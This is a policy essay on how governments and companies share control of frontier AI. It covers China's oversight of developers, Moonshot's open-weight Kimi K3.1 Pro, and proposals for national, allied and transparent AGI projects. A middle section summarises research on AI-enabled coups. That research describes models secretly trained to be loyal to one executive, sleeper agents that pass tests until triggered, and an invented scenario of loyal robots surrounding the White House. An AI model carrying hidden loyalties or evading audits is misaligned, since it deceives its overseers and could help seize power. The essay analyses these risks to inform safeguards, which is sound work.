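Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and in December Meta agreed to buy it for at least $2 billion. Nobody had threatened to seize the company, so milder pressures and the appeal of foreign money were enough to make it leave. Chinese officials opened an investigation within two weeks of the agreement, banned the purchase in April 2026 and ordered the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it would be independent again. If founders can't sell to foreigners even after moving abroad, the threat that they will leave restrains Beijing less than it used to, although engineers can still quit or put in less effort.

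The Cairo Review expects harsher measures if, for example, an indispensable laboratory resists official guidance, a model causes a disaster, war threatens over Taiwan, American developers cross a dangerous threshold first, or the state loses control over computing power. That loss of control could come through offshore clusters, which Chinese developers already depend on. Even in these cases, the Review expects tighter licensing and compulsory government access before any formal takeover.

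### A race from behind

Liang told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which he thought put it two years behind. In 2025 America's four biggest technology companies together put $350 billion or more into AI, and comparable Chinese firms put in under $40 billion. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, said in January that the gap between the two countries' models might not have narrowed at all.

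Comparisons of released models suggest a much smaller gap. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's latest model, about three months behind the best public closed models in early December. In October the research group Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models at six to seven months in cybersecurity. The true gap is probably longer than three months because American companies also have stronger models they haven't released. But Liang's two-year figure looks too pessimistic for the models customers can use.

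Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that a trailing team has more reason to take risks. Several people at Chinese laboratories similarly told Graylin that developers short of chips are more likely to skimp on testing. They had an interest in saying so, because they want Washington to relax its chip controls. But the same safety tests do take up a larger share of a company's computing power when it has less of it.

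The state has not slowed private developers down. None of its main instruments limits the size of training runs or requires a pause for safety, and state money helps DeepSeek move faster. Its founder, Liang, remains committed to building AGI, according to Jiang (2026) in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. Other Chinese laboratories treat AGI as one long-term goal among several and define it modestly, as AI smart enough to do human work, so they may see the race to build it as less decisive than some Americans do.

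Chinese officials want both cooperation and an advantage. Xi presented AI as a public good at the Shanghai conference, and in September China and the United States set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Meanwhile, the hacking capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to try to build their own versions.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and practice environments to keep outsiders from misusing the model. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the finished model scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

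Moonshot's previous model scored 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The new model's score was 48 points higher, but would have been 57.5 points higher without the measures to reduce its hacking skills, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. Much of a model's hacking ability is presumably general coding skill, which the company wanted to keep.

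Moonshot then published the weights on November 4. A capable group could train the model further on the material Moonshot left out. If someone finds a dangerous use, Moonshot can't block the user or fix the copies already in circulation.

Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That standard makes some sense, since attackers gain less from a model weaker than those they can already use. But the strongest models are closed, so their developers can watch for attacks and cut off customers. Developers lose that control over a slightly weaker model when they publish its weights. Publication also limits how long defenders can benefit from early access to the best closed models. If Epoch AI's estimate holds, defenders have roughly half a year to fix the vulnerabilities they find with those models before attackers can download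 a similar one.

One good reply is that open models help organisations inspect old software that nobody else will check, often without sending their code to another company. Another comes from an engineer at Zhipu, who told Cheung and Wang that few people have the computing power to run the largest models at a threatening scale. That reply is less convincing for a criminal group that needs only a few successful break-ins.

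It's unclear how much of Moonshot's caution came from the state. Moonshot announced the cuts about a week after the draft controls, too soon for it to have retrained such a large model in response, though officials had been consulting companies for months. The draft does little to restrict the publication of models. It bans exports of malware-generating technology, but it is not obvious that a general coding model counts as such technology, and open-source releases can get licences easily. Chinese officials check what chatbots tell the public about politics much more thoroughly than whether published models could be used to attack computer systems, such as a hospital's.

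### What a company can refuse

Chinese developers have commercial freedom. ByteDance keeps its main models closed, Moonshot publishes its models, and Alibaba does both, after an internal argument over whether openness was costing it revenue. Liang's partnership and the startups' resistance suggest that companies can also bargain over state shareholdings.

Private developers can't refuse censorship and stay in business in mainland China. Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results in 2010 and had to move the service to Hong Kong. A Chinese company has no comparable place to move, and open disagreement can hurt it even on less sensitive subjects. In October 2020 Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks officials had stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and in 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for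 abusing its market power.

Surveillance is the more dangerous use. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to help the intelligence services and keep that help secret. Private companies have long supplied the police with facial recognition, and in 2019 the United States put SenseTime and Megvii on a trade blacklist over the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Language models could help the police monitor conversations as well as faces. In 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that had asked ChatGPT to help design tools for monitoring social media, and it linked those accounts to Chinese government bodies.

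The Cairo Review sees no evidence that China's frontier laboratories are deeply involved with its military. This offers limited reassurance, because the police and the army can use a model without the laboratory's permission once its weights are published. Anthropic was able to put two limits in a contract and go to court when the Pentagon punished it, whereas Moonshot, by publishing its weights, gave up control over how anyone, including the Chinese government, uses Kimi K3.1 Pro.

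Open weights also take some power away from the state. In 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions about topics the Chinese government censors. People abroad can use such a version freely, but a company that offered it to the public in China would break the registration rules.

### Shared control or one-party rule

Much of this would probably be similar under another political system. Meta published the weights of powerful models for years without urging from the US government, so open release does not depend on one-party rule. Chinese companies develop AI quickly because they have rivals at home and a stronger competitor abroad, and a democratic government in China's position might well fund them too.

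China's censorship of AI models comes from one-party rule, not from the 1% stakes or the registration system. A democratic state could use both without testing whether models refuse political questions. One-party rule lets the Party decide what these instruments are for and removes most of the outsiders who could object. In the United States, the press, an oversight board and Congress eventually curbed the bulk collection of telephone records. Chinese journalists, courts and legislators can't impose such limits against the Party's wishes.

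Refusal is harder to attribute to one cause or the other, but postwar Japan offers a useful comparison. Under elected governments, its trade ministry, MITI, steered private industry through loans, import permits and informal "guidance". In 1963 it sought a law that would have given it more power over industries such as carmaking, but parliament let the bill lapse, and Honda began selling cars although the ministry wanted fewer carmakers. In 1965 Sumitomo Metal publicly refused to cut steel production, but it gave in soon after the ministry threatened to restrict its imports of coking coal.

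Japan's parliament could refuse the ministry's demands, and sometimes a determined company could too. But even in that democracy, a company that depended on the state for an essential input gave in. China's developers are only partly dependent on the state in this way while they can rent Nvidia chips abroad. If they come to rely on domestic chips, state capital and state customers, they will find it harder to refuse the government, whoever runs it.

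## One national project run by government and companies together

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has merged its country's leading AI developers. Some Americans want their government to merge the US developers into a centralised project, run jointly with the companies, that would do all the country's frontier training. Of all the forms of shared control, this would bring government and companies closest together and make the country most dependent on one developer.

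### The proposals of 2024

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would merge, more or less voluntarily, and form a joint venture with the big cloud companies and the government. Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, where they would face strict vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.

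Aschenbrenner thought the companies might work with the Pentagon much as Boeing does, so the government wouldn't have to own them. Once the most dangerous period had passed, they could sell civilian products, as Boeing sold the 707 airliner after building bombers. But the government would guard the data centres and command the military uses. It would have custody and make most of the important decisions, so the companies' role would be roughly that of the Manhattan Project's contractors.

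His main argument was that a private company probably couldn't keep its model weights from Chinese spies without extensive help from American intelligence. He also objected to any chief executive commanding what might become the world's most powerful weapon. He thought competing companies would find it hard to slow down for safety, whereas a single project with a lead could use some of that lead to take precautions. He feared that ordinary regulation would be too slow for a crisis that changed every week.

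In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. It wanted the government to offer long-term contracts to leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, so private firms would have done much of the work. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites the recommendation as one of a growing number of calls for government involvement, and asserts that China's Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory.

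*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) compared the essay's forecasts with events up to May 21, 2026. Most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts it examined had come true, had gained support or were on course, but most of the political ones had not. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had loosened export controls.

Aschenbrenner expected a frightening demonstration, such as AI that could hack critical systems by itself, to push the government into action. The hacking capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos had a similar effect in 2026, but officials responded with release reviews and an export order and kept the companies separate. Some of his predicted dates run to 2028, so he could still be right about the merger.

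The government may not need to buy AI companies to combine them into a single project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests that the president might be able to do this by compelling companies to accept defence contracts under the Defense Production Act, the law Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. A court might well decide that using the act to merge an entire industry goes beyond what Congress intended.

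Aschenbrenner called a government project inevitable. Hadshar and Davidson dispute this in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They argue that rising costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If developing AGI costs $100 billion and brings in $250 billion, two companies could each develop it, split the revenue, and still make a $25 billion profit apiece. The government can also protect national security through contracts and partnerships, without a merger.

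### Less racing at home, perhaps more abroad

A single project would have no American competitor, which would remove the most obvious reason to cut corners on safety. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit is smaller than it looks. Teams inside one project can still race, as the nuclear laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore did. Regulation might be enough to keep separate companies from cutting corners. Competition can also make AI safer, because developers scrutinise their rivals' systems and publish safety research to look more responsible.

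The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Government reviews delayed two companies' releases by a few weeks and didn't limit training, so regulation has done much less to slow the race than Hadshar and Davidson hoped it could. Their point about competition looks stronger, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's, and Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

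The effect on China is harder to predict. Merging the companies' chips could speed up American development and lengthen the lead over China, which would give the Americans more time to pause when their systems became dangerous. But China's government might respond by centralising its own AI development, and a large American project might suffer from bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas. The table uses invented numbers to show how much depends on these reactions.

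| Months until each country builds AGI (illustrative) | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several American companies | 24 | 30 | 6 |
| One project, and China doesn't react | 18 | 30 | 12 |
| One project, and China speeds up equally | 18 | 24 | 6 |
| One project with heavy bureaucracy, and China speeds up | 22 | 24 | 2 |

If China doesn't react, the American lead doubles. If China speeds up equally, the lead stays the same and everyone has six fewer months to prepare. If the project is also heavily bureaucratic, the Americans have almost no time to spare.

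China's shortage of chips makes the more favourable outcome somewhat more likely, because merging Chinese laboratories would not produce more chips. But Beijing could pool the chips its companies already use, try harder to steal American models, or blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

A longer lead also helps only if the leader is willing to slow down. Politicians who had justified an enormous project by the need to beat China would find it hard to announce a pause, even with a year's lead. The United States did not slow its atomic bomb project after learning that Germany was far behind.

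### Fewer targets and heavier attacks

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and could draw on the government's best protection, but it would also be a more tempting target. Hadshar and Davidson expect that China might attack it earlier and with more effort, which would leave the project less time to build its defences. If the project grew larger than all the separate companies combined, it might also have more employees and buildings to protect.

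If a foreign intelligence service has a 20% chance of stealing the weights from each of three companies, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A single project would be less secure only if heavier attacks on it raised its risk above 49%. That seems unlikely if the project is much better guarded, so security is one of the stronger arguments for merging.

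How much merging would improve security depends on how well the government could protect the companies separately. If officials helped cut each company's risk of theft to 5%, the chance of at least one theft would fall to 14%, and merging would improve security much less. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several developers, but they admit that they aren't security experts.

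They also argue that better defences would stop many criminal groups and weaker states, which, unlike China, could not respond by trying much harder to steal the models. A merger would therefore probably do more to prevent misuse by other outsiders than to keep American models from China.

### Fewer people able to object

Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. Rivals are the outsiders with the best technical knowledge and the strongest motive to expose wrongdoing. They also give a developer a reason to sell its best models, since customers can go elsewhere. Without rivals, the people running the project could keep its most capable systems to themselves, leaving everyone else less able to resist or even understand what they were doing.

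The project would also have much closer ties to the government, because the president and senior officials could give one developer much more attention than they could give each of five. As officials and managers worked together every day, their judgments would become less independent, and a dual veto is of little use unless the two sides judge independently.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon might have gone differently in a joint national project. Hegseth could punish Anthropic partly because other companies were willing to replace it. A developer with no competitors would be harder to replace, but that might not strengthen its veto. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, the government would guard the site and the weights, and the researchers could not easily leave. The government could therefore keep using a model that its makers had refused to support, at least until the model became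 outdated.

Letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models could reduce these dangers, as could a law forbidding the project to lobby politicians, buy advertising or invest in media companies. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would last, because a government can repeal them when they become inconvenient, whereas a company with rivals must satisfy its customers to survive.

### A tentative verdict and its critics

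Hadshar and Davidson conclude that the overall effect of centralising development in one project is very unclear. Their best guess is that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They think how well a project is run matters more than whether there is one project or several, and they would rather work on improving both arrangements than campaign for either.

They list several ways they could be wrong, including that only a single project might be secure enough and that companies might escape any regulation strong enough to slow them down. They also put the risk of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10%, lower than many researchers do. Someone who thinks the risk is 40% has much more reason to accept a dangerous concentration of power if it allows more careful development.

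Another objection to having several projects is that each one adds a chance of catastrophe. If five developers each have an independent 5% chance of building an AI that escapes control and causes a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A single project would be riskier in this respect only if its own chance of catastrophe was above 23%.

This objection is reasonable, but the projects' risks are unlikely to be independent. Developers use similar methods, so they may all succeed or fail together. More projects also mean more chances that one careful company might discover a way to make AI safe and share it, or produce evidence of danger that persuades governments to stop the others. But the case for fewer projects gets stronger as systems become powerful enough for one failure to ruin everyone.

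Aschenbrenner thought private control was the greater threat to democracy. He argued that American courts, elections and military traditions have limited the government's power for centuries, while OpenAI's special board failed its first test. He compared AI to nuclear weapons, which the public doesn't control by letting several companies have their own. He wanted Congress involved, and suggested that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials.

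The comparison with nuclear weapons is useful, but it assumes that people inside the state could still refuse orders. Aschenbrenner gave the example of generals who disobey illegal orders. If AI systems replaced enough soldiers and officials, there might be nobody left in a position to refuse.

### Three routes to a coup

The central worry in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, is that a small group could seize power using AI that outperforms top human experts at skills such as strategy, hacking and weapons design. The paper describes three ways this could happen, and shared control affects each differently.

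One risk is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. Even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders or tell the press, but loyal AI could replace them. A president might demand that military robots put presidential orders above the law, and a war or crisis might give officials an excuse to deploy the robots before anyone had settled whether orders or the law came first. A few loyal units could be enough to seize power, since many past coups needed only a few battalions.

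A company separate from the government can train its model to refuse illegal orders, and the government can't rewrite their contract alone. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend contracts that let either side veto particularly dangerous projects or deployments. Anthropic's refusal to supply lethal autonomous weapons was a limited version of such a veto, although its stated concern was reliability. In a joint project, the company's engineers might answer to the same officials whose illegal orders the model is supposed to refuse.

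The second route is for a chief executive to order the AI systems that do the company's research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could build the same loyalty into its successors, and the military would eventually buy these systems. They would pass their tests and follow normal orders until he told them to act. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models whose aims stay hidden until a particular condition occurs.

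Government involvement should help against a disloyal executive, because officials have good reason to look for hidden loyalties in the AI and could demand the training data and code. But auditors would also need AI good enough to find those loyalties. If there is only one leading project, the best AI for the audit is the project's own, which may have the same hidden loyalty. With several projects, one developer's models can check another's. Buying weapons from several manufacturers is not enough protection if they all use the same project's AI to design them.

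The authors illustrate this with an invented government programme, Project Prometheus. Its director, Dr Reeves, replaces the human researchers with AI systems that obey only him, and has them hide the same loyalty in everything they build. Outside organisations test the systems rigorously but can't detect the hidden loyalty. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves's robots surround the White House. The story identifies a point where someone could have stopped him, though it is not evidence that a coup is likely. If different human teams had kept control of different stages of development, Reeves could not have done everything alone.

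The third route is exclusive access, in which a few executives or officials keep the most capable AI for themselves, perhaps by citing security. They could use it to win elections unfairly, find legal loopholes or hack into the military's systems. If a company and the president's officials shared access, neither would have it alone, but they could still use it together against everyone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would therefore also give closely monitored access to dangerous capabilities to legislators from all the major parties, independent auditors and some of the project's ordinary employees. Giving a dozen more trusted people access is unlikely to let terrorists obtain a capability, but it makes a conspiracy much harder to hide.

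A determined leader might abolish these safeguards. The paper argues that removing some of them would require other people's consent, and that many potential coup leaders are opportunists who would never start if the means weren't readily available. This is plausible, but the argument is strongest while the people whose consent is needed still have some power of their own.

They prefer several developers and advise against a single project unless other risks make it necessary. If the government creates one anyway, they prefer a public-private partnership to nationalization, with oversight from Congress and the courts.

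### Splitting the project from the products

Davidson has suggested a design, which Hadshar and Davidson describe briefly, that might keep some benefits of a single project while giving it less power. One project would do all the pre-training, the stage in which a model learns general patterns from enormous amounts of data. It would also test for catastrophic risks and do whatever further training those two jobs required, including training AI research assistants. The law would forbid it to do anything else.

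Six or more private companies would then adapt the project's models, build products and sell access to them. They would also do the safety checks for particular uses, such as medicine. The project would have no products to sell, so it could not charge the public monopoly prices or spend profits on politics. American companies would compete for customers but not to train the largest model.

The arrangement resembles an electricity network in which one company owns the power lines and others compete to sell the electricity. Unlike Aschenbrenner's joint venture, it would give each side a role the other could not easily take over.

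But if each of the six companies received a copy of the weights, thieves would have seven places to attack, and the project would lose much of its security advantage. The weights would be safer if the companies adapted the models inside the project's own data centres, but the project could then watch their work and cut off any company that offended its managers or the government. Firm rules on equal access that a court could enforce would be essential.

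The split would not prevent secret loyalties either. If someone hid one in the original model and it survived the later training, all six companies would unknowingly sell models that contained it. The project's staff would also have the best AI research assistants and could become dangerously powerful without selling anything. Davidson accepts that more work is needed to establish whether anyone could restrict the project in this way.

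Changes in training have also made the boundary harder to draw. Developers now get many of their improvements from later stages of training, such as practice on mathematical and programming problems. If the companies could do unlimited training of that kind, they could keep racing from the project's model. They would have less to compete over if the project did all of it.

The opposite approach is to keep several developers and place a few strict limits on the leader. Hadshar and Davidson suggest, for example, that a central body could approve any attempt to train a much more capable model. The leader might also have to sell rivals the weights of a model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. These sales would limit the leader's advantage, but each would create another copy to protect.

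### Playing out the race

Since nobody can run an experiment with real governments, researchers have studied people playing their roles in a game. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, totaling almost 200 hours. Teams represented the United States, China and technology companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, and competed for researchers, data and computing power as they tried to build AI that would transform the world. An independent specialist then interviewed the three senior facilitators about what they had seen between September 2020 and July 2024.

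In the games, companies usually raced, and they often emphasised safety to governments while giving it a low priority in private. Players stole each other's weights or algorithms in most games. The teams tended to divide into American and Chinese blocs, and the losing side often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI.

Cooperation usually came only when a government imposed it. Chinese players found it easier to nationalize companies, while American players found it easier to form public-private partnerships. These interventions allowed the teams to agree on slower progress and more safety work. But the teams still struggled to trust each other, and they often deceived each other even after an agreement.

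This gives some support to the idea that a partnership can coordinate companies that would otherwise race. It also supports Hadshar and Davidson's doubts about China, since organising companies at home did not settle the conflict between the blocs. Gruetzemacher and colleagues became more worried about war as they ran more games, and came to think that a good outcome often required an agreement that let democratic and non-democratic governments keep their independence.

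The evidence is weak, however. It comes mostly from three facilitators' recollections, and the summary of their findings doesn't compare how often games with and without partnerships ended well. The designers also wanted to teach players about catastrophic risks, which may have made disasters and government intervention more common. A player who deceives a partner faces no consequences after the game ends, whereas a real company has to deal with the same officials next year.

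### Public research and many developers

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, recommends almost the reverse of a secret merger. Its *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, sets out "Plan A", a detailed scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race and delay superintelligence until 2040. In this scenario, almost all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. *AI 2040* presents this as what governments should do, and doesn't predict that they will. Axios' *First look* reported on the proposal in July 2026.

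Companies would still own and run their data centres, so this too is shared control. American and Chinese inspectors would monitor training and enforce joint limits on it. Anyone could buy computing time in these data centres and experiment on the newest models with the same access as a company's own researchers.

The weights would remain secret. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, describes limiting the information leaving a research site to about one megabyte a second, with a public copy of everything that leaves. At that rate, stealing a model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take 23 days if the thief used the whole connection. It would take more than six years if the thief could disguise the stolen data as 1% of the traffic.

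Algorithms are much smaller, and a researcher can remember them. The supplement compares three levels of openness and gives very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects.

| Arrangement | What leaves the research site | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, methods and results | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Edited reports, and researchers who come and go | 47% |
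| Algorithmic security | Almost no information, and researchers stay inside | 14% |

The finished weights also go to separate data centres that serve customers. Aschenbrenner's secure site would be close to the bottom row. He worried most about theft, while the AI Futures Project worries more that a few officials will make bad decisions with advice from companies with a stake in the outcome. Under total transparency, academics and rival companies could check a developer's safety claims, and courts could see whether a regulator was being fair. It would also be much harder to give a model a hidden loyalty if outsiders could follow each step of its training.

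The plan also adds a second government with very different interests. American officials and executives might agree to hide something from the American public, but Chinese inspectors would usually have no reason to help them. The inspectors would therefore be a more independent check than a government and its own supplier are on each other. This check would fail if the two governments colluded, perhaps because both wanted to monitor their own citizens.

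One argument for publishing algorithms is that it would reduce racing, because a company gains little from a discovery that its competitors can copy at once. But companies could still compete for chips, and publication would shrink the leader's advantage. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with almost no advantage takes almost no precautions. Publishing research without the treaty's limits on training could therefore make the race worse.

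Developers might also avoid tests that could embarrass them, since they couldn't hide the results. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* objects that governments can't take back research once they have published it, and argues for plans that people can change later. That objection is a good reason to begin with filtered reports and publish more over time, although companies would then have more reason to keep searching for secret advantages.

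Leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch are expected to oppose the proposal, because they would have to give valuable knowledge to their rivals. The countries' current talks on advanced AI are far from an agreement to let inspectors into each other's data centres. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the proposal as basically an arms control deal, and such deals usually require each side to believe it can catch the other cheating.

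A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that the American government doesn't simply take over the companies in any of its scenarios. Frightened voters might prefer a takeover to a complicated treaty, and a government that believed superintelligence was so dangerous might not want to leave it to private companies. This omission is a serious gap in the plan. The fear that led Washington to negotiate could also lead it to revive Aschenbrenner's project, which it could start without China's agreement.

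## A partnership of allied states and companies

A national project would leave America's allies dependent on whatever Washington chose to share. In September 2024 Belfield proposed including them and the leading companies in a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership". People often call ideas like this a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together. CERN can include rival countries because particle physics has little military use, but Belfield would exclude China because frontier AI has many military uses.

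### From a pilot to most of the frontier

The members would be the United States and democratic allies such as Britain, France, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The companies would include AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the chip designer Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC, and ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Together they would pay for an enormous computing cluster in the United States, which American security agencies would guard. Belfield describes five phases.

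1. Members agree on a pilot and commit to buying the next generation of AI chips, because other customers have already ordered the current one.
2. They build a cluster and train one frontier model, with thorough testing before, during and after. Users in member countries reach the model through a central service, or licensed companies and agencies receive copies of the weights.
3. If the pilot succeeds, members decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger cluster.
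4. The remaining private and national projects join, until the partnership does most or all of the largest training runs.
5. The partnership shares evidence about its training with rivals such as China, as countries do under arms control treaties.

Private developers could legally keep training frontier models during the fourth phase. But chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership, which would pass them on once it had the next generation. A company outside the partnership could train smaller models or build on the partnership's models, but it could hardly compete at the frontier with older chips. In practice, the arrangement comes close to a ban on private frontier training.

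Belfield expects the American government to make the main decisions, since voting could cause gridlock or leave the United States outvoted. The government would notify and consult the allies and companies, whose main power would be to withdraw.

### The ranking

Belfield ranks this partnership against a private project and a national one on seven properties, where 1 is best.

| Property | Allied | National | Private |
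|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Secure | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Safe | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Non-adversarial | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Peaceful | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Not prone to misuse | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Feasible | 3 | 2 | 1 |

"Secure" means that outsiders can't steal the model, and "not prone to misuse" refers to misuse by whoever deploys it. A "non-adversarial" project avoids harmful races, while a "peaceful" one avoids provoking instability or war.

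The private project is the most feasible because several already exist. It ranks last on legitimacy because a company would make decisions for all of humanity, with little guarantee that it would share the benefits. It also ranks last on security and safety because of weak defences and commercial pressure.

The national project is the most secure, thanks to strict vetting and guarded sites. It ranks last on both properties related to conflict because other states may fear it will use its AI against them. It also ranks last on misuse because it concentrates power in one government.

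The allied project ranks first on legitimacy because several elected governments would take part. It should also have a clear lead, which would give it time to work on safety, and it would struggle to plan a surprise attack without an ally or a company finding out. Its security is slightly worse than a national project's because more countries would have access. The Los Alamos spy Klaus Fuchs, for example, was a British citizen. The allied project is also the least feasible because so many parties have to agree.

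### Why the ranks don't add up

The ranks add up to 16 for the private project, 16 for the national one and 10 for the allied one. These totals don't settle which project is best, because ranks don't show how far apart the options are. The table would look the same if the allied project were only slightly safer than the national one and almost impossible to set up.

The total also depends on how Belfield divided the properties. The "non-adversarial" and "peaceful" rows have identical ranks for nearly the same reason, the fear a project causes abroad. Counting them as one property would break the tie between the national and private projects, with the national project scoring 13 and the private one 14.

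Feasibility differs from the other six properties because a project that never happens can't be legitimate, safe or peaceful. Whether a partnership is worth attempting depends on its chance of success and on what a failed attempt would leave behind. Suppose, for illustration, that a working allied partnership is worth 10 points, private competition 6 and a national project 4. If a failed attempt would leave the companies as they were, trying is worthwhile even if success is unlikely. But Washington might merge the companies first and then fall out with its allies, leaving a national project. If failure would have that result, the attempt would need a better than one-in-three chance of success to beat private competition. This is why it matters that Belfield's proposal starts with a pilot, during which the private developers carry on.

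### Adding states and adding companies

Unlike the national option, the allied one includes other governments and brings in companies as partners. Belfield doesn't rank an American partnership without allies or an allied laboratory run by governments alone, but the arguments for the ranks still give a fair idea of which advantages come from allies and which come from companies.

| Property | What other governments add | What companies add |
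|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | The consent of several electorates | Little, and private profit may reduce it |
| Secure | More people and places to protect | Staff who are used to much looser rules |
| Safe | Control over chip supplies, which lengthens the lead | Engineers who know how the models fail |
| Non-adversarial and peaceful | Partners who would probably learn of an attack and could object | A few more people who would have to keep the secret |
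| Not prone to misuse | Officials who owe nothing to the American president | Some chance of refusal, unless the misuse is profitable |
| Feasible | Money and chipmaking machines, but slow negotiations | Investors' money, skilled staff and no need for a takeover |

The allied project owes most of its first-place rankings to the inclusion of other governments. Including companies mainly makes the project easier to set up. When Belfield was writing, technology companies made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A project that stopped them from profiting could therefore damage the whole stock market, which gives Washington a strong reason to let them take part.

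So the ranking supports involving several countries much more than it supports sharing control between companies and the state. An American partnership without allies would alarm other countries about as much as a state-run project would. A laboratory run by allied governments, with no companies involved, would keep most of the advantages if those governments could pay for it and staff it.

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill compares an international project with two alternatives. Compared with a US government project, it would limit any one country's power and be more legitimate, but it would also be more bureaucratic and perhaps harder to secure. Compared with regulated private companies, it would probably reduce racing and improve security, but it would concentrate power more and might reduce innovation.

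MacAskill and Belfield therefore disagree about the danger of misuse by those in control. Belfield ranks the allied project above private companies on this risk, while MacAskill counts abuse of power as one of its main disadvantages. Who is right depends on whether the allies could stop the United States. In Belfield's version they could complain or leave, but the United States would still have the cluster and the weights if they left, so ranking the project first on this risk looks too generous.

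Britain and Canada gave the Manhattan Project research and scientists. A secret agreement in 1943 required Britain's consent before the United States used the bomb against another country, and Britain consented in July 1945. After the war, the United States shut both countries out of its bomb program.

### The F-35 as a precedent

Belfield thinks the F-35 fighter is a better model than CERN. Lockheed Martin builds the aircraft under American leadership, and partner countries share the costs. Partners fall into three tiers, which differ in how much they pay, how much technology they receive, what work their companies can bid for and how soon they get aircraft.

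Belfield puts the F-35's initial research and development cost at $400 billion and compares it to the cost of a very large training cluster. That figure is far too high for development alone. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, gives these estimates in *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), not adjusted for inflation.

| Estimated cost (billions of dollars) | 2001 | 2012 | 2023 |
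|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 34.4 | 55.2 | 87.4 |
| Buying the aircraft | 196.6 | 335.7 | 393.8 |
| Total, with construction | 233.0 | 395.7 | 485.2 |

Belfield's $400 billion figure for the F-35 is close to the program's 2012 total, most of which was the price of the aircraft. A government can spread those purchases over decades and buy fewer if the jets perform poorly. Most of the money for a training cluster has to be spent before anyone has seen the model, so the F-35's development cost is the better comparison. The F-35 is a precedent for an alliance spending tens of billions of dollars in advance, but not hundreds of billions.

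Belfield also warns that the programme is notorious for overruns. According to GAO, the Pentagon completed the last phase of the original development in March 2024, more than a decade late. GAO mostly blames the decision to start without mature technology and to build aircraft while engineers were still designing and testing key parts. Foreign partners were not the main problem. But an AI partnership would face a similar problem, because it would have to order its next cluster before it fully understood its last model. Open models follow the best closed ones so closely that even a one-year delay could leave the partnership with a model that anyone could match for free.

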